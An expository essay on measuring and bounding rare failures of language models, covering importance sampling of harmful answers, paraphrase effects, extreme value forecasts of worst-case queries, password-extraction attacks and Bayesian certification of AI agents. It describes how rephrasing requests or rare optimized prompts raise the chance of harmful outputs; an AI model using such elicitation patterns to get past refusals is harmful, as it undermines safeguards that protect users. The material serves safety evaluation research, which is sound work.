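Angell and colleagues took 313 requests that a model should refuse from the StrongREJECT benchmark and added no tricks to get around the refusal. They sampled 10,000 answers per request from each of five models and had another model judge which answers were harmful. The table compares the results with the usual practice of checking one answer per request, generated by always picking the most likely next token.

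| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Same, 10,000 answers each | Requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

For the weighted estimates, they altered each model to comply with harmful requests more often and sampled from the altered version. They kept it close enough to the original for the weights to stay manageable. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples.

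Angell and colleagues also measured how often two of the models flatter users or invent facts in response to harmless but leading questions, using 20 questions for each behavior. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size, and the improvement was largest for flattery, the rarer behavior. They conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

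The direct estimates used as ground truth are also uncertain at such low rates. A direct estimate of 1 in 10,000 comes from a single harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Agreement with this estimate shows little more than that the weighted estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, these requests make up most of the benchmark (last column of the table). An evaluator would most need a better method for these requests, but nobody has checked the weighted estimates for them.

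One published estimate is 5 × 10^−12, for Phi-4's answers to a request for ways to demean people. At that rate, a direct test would need about 200 billion answers to find one failure. Finding none in 10,000 answers would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. By Markov's inequality, the weighted samples show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 2.5 × 10^−13, a twentieth of the estimate. These upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about a billion. The estimate could also miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely produces. If Phi-4 gave such an answer once in a million tries, the true rate would be 200,000 times the estimate.

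When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, the estimated harm rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the request with the estimate of 5 × 10^−12, the worst paraphrase had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers sampled for each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of their worst paraphrases. A bound for one wording therefore doesn't apply to the whole topic, although the researchers also use their estimates to forecast the worst rate among unseen requests.

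### Arithmetic errors and the 156-fold saving

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, vary the question instead of the answer. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. They wrote nine templates for school word problems, each with blanks for names and numbers that give about 100,000 versions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question between 4 and 24 times, and they counted a failure if the majority was wrong.

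The remaining failures cluster around particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The researchers use this pattern to learn a better sampling distribution in ten rounds:

1. Draw questions from the current distribution, which at first gives every value of a blank the same chance.
2. Among the questions that the model gets wrong, count how often each value appears, correcting for the current sampling probabilities.
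3. Shift the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward these counts, and repeat.

They then draw weighted samples from the final distribution and calculate how many questions direct sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. The next table shows some of the reductions in the number of questions needed.

| Model and problem | Failure rate with 16 votes | Saving with 4 votes | Saving with 8 votes | Saving with 16 votes |
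|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvesting fruit | 0.095% | 1.06-fold | 2.75-fold | 156-fold |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 0.061% | 3.7-fold | 6.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Gemini, popping corn | 2.6% | 1.1-fold | None | None |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, as no other combination of model and template reached 18-fold. It also depends on the 16 votes, which remove most random slips and leave errors that the model repeats on the same numbers. A user who asks only once gets a single answer without a vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective for such answers because their errors are more scattered.

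These savings are easier to check than those for harmful answers, because the researchers could go through all the questions in a template. They stored 16 to 40 answers to each question and computed the true failure rate from a billion votes drawn from those answers. They could then see how often their 99% intervals contained the true rate.

The intervals extend 2.58 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which relies on a normal approximation that can fail, as it did for the server agent's log. Kim and colleagues therefore drew 100 separate samples for each setting and kept the setting only if at least 98 of the intervals contained the true rate. The reported savings come from the passing settings that used the fewest resources. A setting whose intervals contain the true rate only 95% of the time would still pass about 12% of the time, so selecting this way from many settings may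 favor intervals that are slightly too narrow. More importantly, evaluators can't run this check unless they already know the true rate.

The savings also exclude templates on which a model never failed, which were four of the nine for gpt-oss-20b and five for Gemini. For these, the paper gives a 99% upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, the zero-failure bound for a million votes. But the votes reuse stored answers to only about 100,000 questions. If each question counts as one independent test, the bound rises to 53 per million.

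### Defensive mixing

Learned sampling distributions can miss some failures, so both studies mix in the original distribution. This precaution, called defensive mixing, limits how large the weights can get.

Kim and colleagues draw each whole question from the original distribution with probability λ, and otherwise from the learned one. Every question then has a sampling probability of at least λ times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which limit the weights to 10, 3.3 and 2.

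Angell and colleagues mix in the original model at every token, so each token's sampling probability is at least λ times its probability under the original model. The ratio of the original probability to the sampling probability is therefore at most 1/λ for one token. These ratios multiply, so the limit for an answer of T tokens is λ^−T. With λ = 0.5 and 100 tokens, this is about 10^30. They also switch back to the original model partway through an answer, after which all ratios are 1. If the switch comes after 10 tokens, the limit falls to 1,024.

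Mixing the two models at every token makes the estimate correct in the long run, but the limit on the weights can be far too high for a useful upper bound from 500 samples. The evaluator could lower that limit to 10 by choosing a model once per answer, generating a tenth of the answers entirely with the original model and the rest with the altered one. If nearly all the harmful answers came from the altered model, the standard error would grow by only about 5%.

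### The failure that the sample misses

Even a limit of 10 leaves a serious problem. Suppose a model fails in a known way with probability 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator has learned to produce that failure in a tenth of all samples. About 100 of 1,000 samples then show the failure, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate.

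The model also has another type of failure, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that the learned distribution never produces. Only a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, so each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing this failure, and a sample of 1,000 misses it 99% of the time. When it is missed, the textbook formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2 in 100,000, while the true overall failure rate is 11 in 100,000. The estimate still looks very reliable because it is based on about a hundred observed failures and has a small standard error.

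A valid upper bound must allow for failures that the sample missed. After 1,000 samples, an unseen type of failure could still have a sampling probability of about 0.003, by the zero-failure bound. Each such failure could have a weight of 10, so the allowance is 0.03, ten times the 0.003 that 1,000 direct tests would give. Importance sampling makes the upper bound worse here because only about 100 of the 1,000 samples come from the original distribution, and 100 direct tests without a failure also give a bound of 0.03.

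The next table shows how the share λ affects the result for 1,000 samples.

| Share from the original distribution | Largest possible weight | Chance of missing the second failure type | Allowance for unseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct testing) | 1 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 99% | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.9% | 30% |

A share of 50% seems a sensible compromise for an evaluator who wants both an accurate estimate and an upper bound. In the study of arithmetic errors, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced one saving from 156-fold to 83-fold and the other from 16-fold to 14-fold, but it would also cut the allowance for unseen failures to a fifth.

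The learning procedure is likely to miss some types of failure, because it raises the probability of values that appeared in failures already found and lowers the probability of the others. A type of failure that never appears in the ten rounds can therefore end up with a lower sampling probability than it had at the start.

An evaluator could get a much lower upper bound by assuming that the sampling distribution covers all failures well. If every harmful answer had a weight of at most 0.01, then 1,000 samples without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the bound from direct testing. The researchers could check such an assumption for the arithmetic templates by going through all the questions, but nobody can do this for the open-ended requests that a chatbot receives.

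As in the earlier cases, the lower bound doesn't need this assumption. In the example with two types of failure, the 1,000 samples show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at least 8 in a million. Importance sampling can therefore give a regulator good grounds to reject a system if its failure rate must be below one in a million, but it can't justify approving one.

### Reaching rare events in steps

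Subset simulation, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues apply it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to prompts that make a model waste computing power on extremely long or repetitive answers. Their tool, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

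For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the tool estimated how often an answer reaches 20,000 tokens:

1. It drew 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. It made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a change only if the new answer still had at least 878 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,719.
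3. It repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the threshold for the longest tenth rose to 8,118.
4. It repeated this once more, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It required 3,700 answers, and sampling that many directly would have produced only about one that long.

Eshra and colleagues compared the tool with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In every case, the tool's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They did not check its accuracy for much rarer events and make no claim about it.

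The method gives an estimate but no upper bound on harm. It searches for prompts that produce very long answers by making small changes to prompts that produce moderately long ones, so it works best when similar prompts lead to answers of similar length. Suppose one strange phrase makes a model write forever, while all similar prompts get short answers. If the first 1,000 prompts don't include the phrase, the small changes in later steps may never reach it, and the estimate would then be too low. If a judge marks harm only as present or absent, there are no intermediate levels for the search to step through, so an evaluator would need a graded score.

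The result also depends on which vocabulary the prompts are drawn from. The tool builds each prompt from 40 tokens by mapping random numbers onto a language model's vocabulary. When the researchers switched from gpt-oss-20b's own vocabulary to that of a small Qwen model, the estimated share of gpt-oss-20b's answers with at least 20,000 tokens fell from 30% to 1.8%. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the same switch reduced the share from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the problem.

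### Adding up the probabilities of answers

Evaluators with access to a model's next-token probabilities can also calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If they find several different harmful answers to a prompt, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the harm rate for that prompt. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, this bound is certain to hold if the judge has classified the answers correctly.

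Nazeri and colleagues compute such lower bounds by searching the tree of possible answers, starting with the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful. In one test of Llama 3.2 3B, generating 1,000 tokens was enough to prove that the harm rate for a prompt was at least 4 in 10 million. Their upper bound, computed by direct sampling, was 5.2%, because 1,000 tokens yield only about 70 complete answers. The bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For another prompt and model, the lower bound was 4 × 10^−34, which is valid but vacuous for any practical decision. A longer search can raise the lower bound but doesn't reduce the upper one.

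To get an upper bound from the same kind of search, an evaluator also has to add up the probabilities of the safe answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total probability of 1 into confirmed safe answers, confirmed harmful answers and everything not yet explored. The harm rate can't be higher than the harmful and unexplored shares combined. This method again relies on counting safe outcomes, but it has no sampling error.

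In the paper's toy example, a model is asked to write a command that lists files, and a command that deletes files counts as harmful. The search always continues from the most probable unfinished answer. After eight steps, it has found safe answers with a total probability of 58% and one harmful answer with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unexplored, so the harm rate is between 9% and 42%.

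The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to elicit private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They called a prompt safe if they could prove that its harm rate was at most 10%, and risky if they could prove that it was higher. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, they proved that 142 of 300 prompts were safe and 54 were risky, and left the other 104 undecided.

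In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two-sided search with their own version of the one-sided search by Nazeri and colleagues, using the same computing budget per prompt. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the one-sided search proved that 20 were risky, compared with 47 for the two-sided search. The one-sided search can never prove that a prompt is safe.

The two-sided method can also bound the share of risky prompts in a whole population, because the 300 prompts are a random sample from it. The published intervals are for the share of prompts that the method proves risky, so they give only a lower bound on the true share. To get an upper bound, an evaluator has to count every prompt that the method does not prove safe. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, that is 158 of the 300 prompts, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 58%.

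Upper bounds from enumeration are hard to reduce because a model can phrase a safe answer in a huge number of ways, each with a tiny probability, and most of them remain unexplored. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, a Qwen model's reasoning about a toxic prompt ended in a decision to refuse, but the method could prove the answer safe in only one.

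Even with answers of at most 32 tokens, the unexplored share shrinks slowly. For insecure code from Qwen3-4B, it averaged 39% after about 220 model runs per prompt, 25% after 1,160 and 15% after 6,100, where each run computes the probabilities for one next token. Changing the search order would not help much, because Wadhwa and colleagues prove that theirs resolves all answers above a given probability in the fewest possible runs.

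If this trend continued, reducing the unexplored share to 0.1% would take hundreds of billions of runs per prompt. Direct testing can show that the harm rate for a prompt is below 0.1% with 3,000 harmless answers, or at most 96,000 runs, if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance that the bound is wrong.

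## When the size of the harm is heavy-tailed: extreme value forecasts

A failure rate counts every failure equally, although one failure may cost ten dollars and another ten million. If losses have no known maximum, an evaluator can record thousands of them and still not know the average loss, because losses too rare to appear in the record may account for much of it. Extreme value theory estimates this missing part by extending the pattern of the largest observed losses. Its forecasts are often useful, but they can't serve as upper bounds on harm without an assumption about losses nobody has observed.

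### What 10,000 losses leave out

Suppose the losses from a system's failures follow the Pareto distribution from the first section, with a minimum of 1, a tail index of 1.1 and a mean of 11. One loss in 10,000 exceeds 10,000^(1/1.1), or about 4,300, so the largest of 10,000 losses is typically around that size. Losses above x contribute a fraction 1/x^0.1 of the mean, which is 43% when x is 4,300. A sample of 10,000 therefore contains only about one loss from the range that accounts for 43% of the expected harm.

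About 91% of such samples average less than 11, and half average less than 7. In the other 9%, a few very large losses push the average above 11, sometimes far above. With a million losses per sample, the typical average rises only to about 8.4.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls the true mean of such data the "shadow mean". It recommends ignoring the sample mean and instead estimating the shape of the distribution and calculating the mean from that. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to war casualties. When the data included smaller wars, the calculated mean was almost three times the sample mean.

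The method works well for the 10,000 Pareto losses. The estimated tail index has a standard error of only 0.011, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 13 on the mean. The 1956 theorem shows that no useful upper bound is possible without some assumption about the tail.

The gain comes entirely from assuming that losses follow a Pareto distribution however large they get. Suppose 1 failure in 100,000 causes an additional loss of 10 million, which raises the true mean to 111. About 90% of samples of 10,000 contain no such loss, and for these the calculation still gives an upper bound of about 13.

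### Extending a fitted tail

Analysts rarely know the shape of a whole distribution. Extreme value theory needs only the tail, which it describes through exceedances, the amounts by which the largest losses exceed a high threshold u. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review the theorem behind it, which dates from the 1970s. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the exceedances can settle into only one family of shapes, the generalized Pareto distributions:

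Pr(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a Pareto tail with index 1/ξ, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + β/|ξ|.

To extend the tail, the analyst fits ξ and β to the exceedances and multiplies the formula by the share of losses above u. In the example, about 63 of 10,000 losses exceed a threshold of 100. With the correct values, ξ = 0.91 and β = 91, the formula gives the exact probability of a loss above 100,000, which is 1 in 316,000, even though the sample probably contains no loss near that size.

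But the analyst has to estimate ξ from those 63 losses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.38. That range includes values below 0.5, where the variance is finite, and values above 1, where even the mean is infinite. If β stays the same, the probability of a loss above 100,000 is about 1 in 200 million at the lower end of the interval and 1 in 32,000 at the upper end.

This uncertainty matters for real losses. Chen and Wang list estimated tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, all low enough to imply an infinite mean. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures, six of eight business lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below it. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can be sure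 a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean.

No actual loss is infinite. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) combines a fitted tail with a known maximum loss, which makes the mean finite. The mean can depend heavily on that maximum. With a tail index of 0.7 and a minimum loss of 1, capping losses at a million gives a mean of about 210, while capping them at a billion gives about 1,670. An analyst who is unsure of the maximum is therefore also unsure of the mean. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results.

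### Forecasting a language model's worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a language model responds to the query with a particular harmful behavior. From a small evaluation, the method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among the many queries of a deployment. It does not forecast how much damage a harmful answer does.

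They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0). The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 10^−12 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−9 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter at each step, so the forecast is 10^−6.75 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−5.06, or about 1 in 115,000, for the worst in 100,000.

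Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. In most tests they counted a single sentence as the harmful answer, because they could calculate its probability without sampling. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal model fitted to all the evaluation queries. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

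| Quantity | Exponential tail | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold that none reached in the evaluation | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is a clear improvement on the log-normal model's 72% but still more than the 5% that a 95% upper bound allows.

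A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to misuse. The researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key ingredient or step. In some cases, no query in the evaluation succeeded more than half the time, but one in the deployment did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases, which would have been a useful warning, but a developer who relied on them would have missed the rest.

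### Forecasts for unseen queries without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from their weighted estimates of each query's harm probability, but they fit no tail. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose harm probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then approximately

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries have a harm probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

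They tested the formula on their 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% as the evaluation set, and the forecasts for the rest were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of almost every request on both sides, so it provides no evidence about how accurate the forecasts would be for requests on new topics.

The formula also fails when τ is above the highest harm probability in the evaluation set, because F(τ) is then 1 and the forecast is 0 for any number of new queries. With 2,317 evaluation queries and 1,000 new ones from the same source, the highest harm probability is equally likely to belong to any of the 3,317, so there is a 30% chance that it belongs to a new one. With a million new queries, a new maximum is almost certain. Angell and colleagues name the limiting distributions of extreme value theory in an appendix but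 don't use them to forecast above the evaluation maximum.

### The case for extrapolation and its main weakness

The gap in that formula is a strong argument for extrapolation. A developer who expects a billion queries has to assume something about the ones worse than any in the evaluation, and assuming there are none is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can collect a test set of a billion queries, but Jones and colleagues point out that extending the fitted line that far takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Extreme value theory also gives a reason to expect a simple tail, and their forecasts were much better than those of a model fitted to all the queries.

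However, going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and their tests covered only extrapolations of less than a thousandfold. The theorem about exceedances describes a limit as the threshold rises, but it doesn't specify how high the threshold must be, and the sample can't show that a chosen threshold is high enough. The zero-failure bound holds for every distribution of failures, as long as the tests are independent and resemble actual use. An evaluator who extrapolates needs those conditions too, plus an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail.

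The forecast assumes that the tail continues in a straight line and that the evaluation includes the kinds of queries that will be riskiest in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. If a kind of attack is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low.

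They found such errors on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at at least some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the highest probability in the deployment was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

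A developer can't correct for this with a fixed safety factor, because the forecast can be wrong in either direction. In a related test of a small Qwen model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. A tail heavier than exponential makes the forecast too low. If the score has a maximum, the forecast can be too high because the line continues past that maximum.

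### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest deployment risks are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they use only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a prompt's risk. In a trial without this restriction, the forecast improved but the highest risk rose from about 11% to over 50%.

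One test of the method used a model instructed never to reveal a password. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the forecast's typical error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3 and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

After the first training attempts on WildChat prompts, the models' replies to ordinary questions consisted mostly of asterisks. With a gentler version of the training, the models still answered normally, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

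This approach makes a straight tail more plausible, but only for the kinds of prompts in the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new sets of prompts but no new kinds, and their method needs deployment-sized data during training. A new kind of attack could still have a risk far above the line.

### Ten exceedances are a sample of ten

The amount of evidence about a tail depends on how many observations fall in it. *Comparing tail forecasts* shows this with prediction intervals, which are supposed to miss a small, fixed share of outcomes. In simulations with normally distributed data, it typically took between about 130 and 240 misses to show that one forecaster was worse than another. The number needed was similar whether the intervals were supposed to miss 20% of outcomes or 0.5%, but collecting that many misses took roughly 40 times as many outcomes at 0.5%.

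By this measure, Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a sample size of ten, even when the evaluation includes 1,000 queries. If the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten observations still has a standard error of about 32%. In the earlier example, the forecast of 1 in 115,000 for the worst query in 100,000 could therefore plausibly have been anything from 1 in 17 million to 1 in 3,500. A larger evaluation helps mainly by moving the ten scores further into the tail, which shortens the extrapolation.

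*Comparing tail forecasts* also examines forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Without assumptions about the tail, data can show that the more optimistic of two such forecasts is worse, but never that it is better. The proof uses Bahadur and Savage's argument, in which a rare, huge loss reverses the ranking. So a developer who wants to replace a cautious forecast of catastrophic losses with a more optimistic one can't justify the change with past losses alone.

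Standard tests don't reveal this problem because optimistic models look accurate in periods without large losses. The paper compared six forecasting models on seven stock indices in windows of 250 trading days. A typical pair of models had nine days per window with a loss beyond at least one model's threshold. When the usual significance test favored the more optimistic model, the ranking on all other days contradicted it 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the test favored the more cautious one.

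### Bounding quantiles and capped losses

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the tail can make a weaker claim, such as one about a quantile (a value that only a given share of losses exceeds). With 10,000 observed losses, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that at most 3 in 10,000 future losses will exceed the largest one observed.

The claim leaves out how large those few losses are. In the Pareto example, the worst 3 in 10,000 losses account for 48% of the expected harm. If those losses were a thousand times larger, the same quantile claim would still hold, but the mean would rise from 11 to about 5,300.

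Another option is to cap each loss and bound the average of the capped losses. Since the cap limits the range, the empirical Bernstein formula gives a valid upper bound on this average. The table shows this bound for 10,000 Pareto losses, assuming the sample mean and variance of the capped losses equal their true values.

| Cap | True average of capped losses | 95% upper bound on it | Share of the true mean left out |
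|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 18 | 36% |
| 1 million | 8.5 | 890 | 23% |

A low cap gives a tight bound, but on less than half of the harm. Raising the cap covers more of the harm but soon makes the bound too loose to be useful. All of these upper bounds, including the 890, apply only to truncated averages, not to the average loss itself.

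A bound on capped losses covers all the harm only if something outside the data enforces the cap, such as a spending limit on an AI agent's bank account. An insurance policy that pays at most $1 million per incident caps only what the insurer pays. The insurer can safely use the bound to set its premium, but the people harmed in a larger accident bear the remaining loss, which the bound does not limit.

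## Certifying an AI system when the bound is too weak

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that pays invoices, and it can tolerate one payment to the wrong account in every 100,000. The agent makes 100,000 realistic test payments without a failure. The zero-failure bound is 3 in 100,000, three times the tolerable rate, and the company can't afford the 200,000 further tests needed to lower it to that rate. The bound is valid but vacuous for this decision. The company can still use evidence from before the tests, release the agent gradually, argue from the agent's design, or certify a narrower claim.

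### Why a vacuous bound is not a warning

The zero-failure bound depends only on the number of tests, so a perfect agent would have got the same bound of 3 in 100,000. To show that the agent is too dangerous, the company would need a lower bound above 1 in 100,000, but after no failures the lower bound is 0. Zhao gives a similar example of a customer-support assistant that is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5% of conversations. Its estimated failure rate is 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The evidence doesn't support accepting the assistant, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5%.

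Passing all 100,000 tests is weak evidence of safety, though the bound of 3 in 100,000 is not. An agent that fails once in a million payments passes all the tests about 90% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 payments passes them 37% of the time. The safer agent is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely to pass. That may be enough if the engineers already had good reasons to think they had the safer agent.

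### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian inference combines such reasons with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the failure rate before testing. Each possible rate then gains or loses probability depending on how well it predicts the results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior.

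In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only one or two facts about the prior, then uses the least favorable distribution that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. For the payment agent, suppose the engineers were 90% confident before testing that it fails at most once in a million payments, and had no opinion about how the other 10% was distributed. The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the rest just above 1 in 100,000. Putting the rest at a much higher rate would weaken the claim less, because testing would probably have exposed an agent that failed that often.

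| Possible failure rate | Probability before testing | Chance of passing 100,000 tests | Product | Probability after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 90% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| Just above 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 36.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the two. The company can now be about 96% confident that the failure rate is tolerable, and 83,000 tests would have been enough for 95%. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death, but only 69 million if there is 90% prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

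This 95% is a degree of belief about one particular system, unlike the 95% of a classical bound. The Bayesian figure is closer to what the company wants to know, but it is no more reliable than the prior. With 10% prior confidence instead of 90%, the company would need about 570,000 tests, almost twice as many as the zero-failure bound requires. The method saves tests here only if prior confidence is above about 56%.

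The prior also limits what the company can claim from testing. However many payments the agent makes correctly, the company can't claim a failure rate below 1 in a million, because the engineers expressed no belief about lower rates.

A single failure can greatly weaken the argument. The least favorable prior then puts the 90% probability at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, since a nearly perfect agent is the least likely to have produced the failure. If that lowest rate is one in a billion, the company needs about a million tests with no second failure, compared with 470,000 under the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the assessor allows for a perfect agent, the failure eliminates the entire 90%, and no number of later successes can restore it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) confirms that under some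 conservative priors, even infinite failure-free operation would not be enough after one failure.

### Where the 90% comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers this figure to allow for doubts about the data and can raise it if the system does well in simulations. For neural networks, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points to generalization bounds, which give an upper limit on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. These bounds generally assume that the new data come from the same distribution.

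The developer of a new kind of AI agent has few similar systems to count, so the 90% may be little more than an opinion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging extreme probabilities. They think an expert can more comfortably say that a very simple program might be perfect than that a complex one fails extremely rarely. This is a reason to base the prior on simple safeguards, as Zhao and colleagues do. A short program that blocks payments to unlisted accounts might be perfect, which nobody can plausibly claim of a language model.

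The 10% of doubt matters even more if the company wants to know the average failure rate. Before testing, the engineers have not ruled out an agent that fails every time, so the worst-case probability that the next payment fails is about 10%. The 1 in a million barely affects this figure because, as with heavy-tailed losses, a small probability of a very large value dominates the average. By the same reasoning, Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 to use 1 in 1,000 as a conservative estimate before any testing.

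Testing reduces this problem quickly. After 100,000 payments without a failure, the worst-case probability that the next payment fails is about 1.4 in a million. But the assessor must find the least favorable prior separately for each question. Before any testing, the prior in the table would have given an average failure probability of 1.9 in a million, about 50,000 times lower than the worst case. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior in this way leads to unjustified optimism.

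### Releasing in stages

The company could also let the agent handle a small number of real payments and expand its use as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalize this common practice in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, without trying to establish a failure rate.

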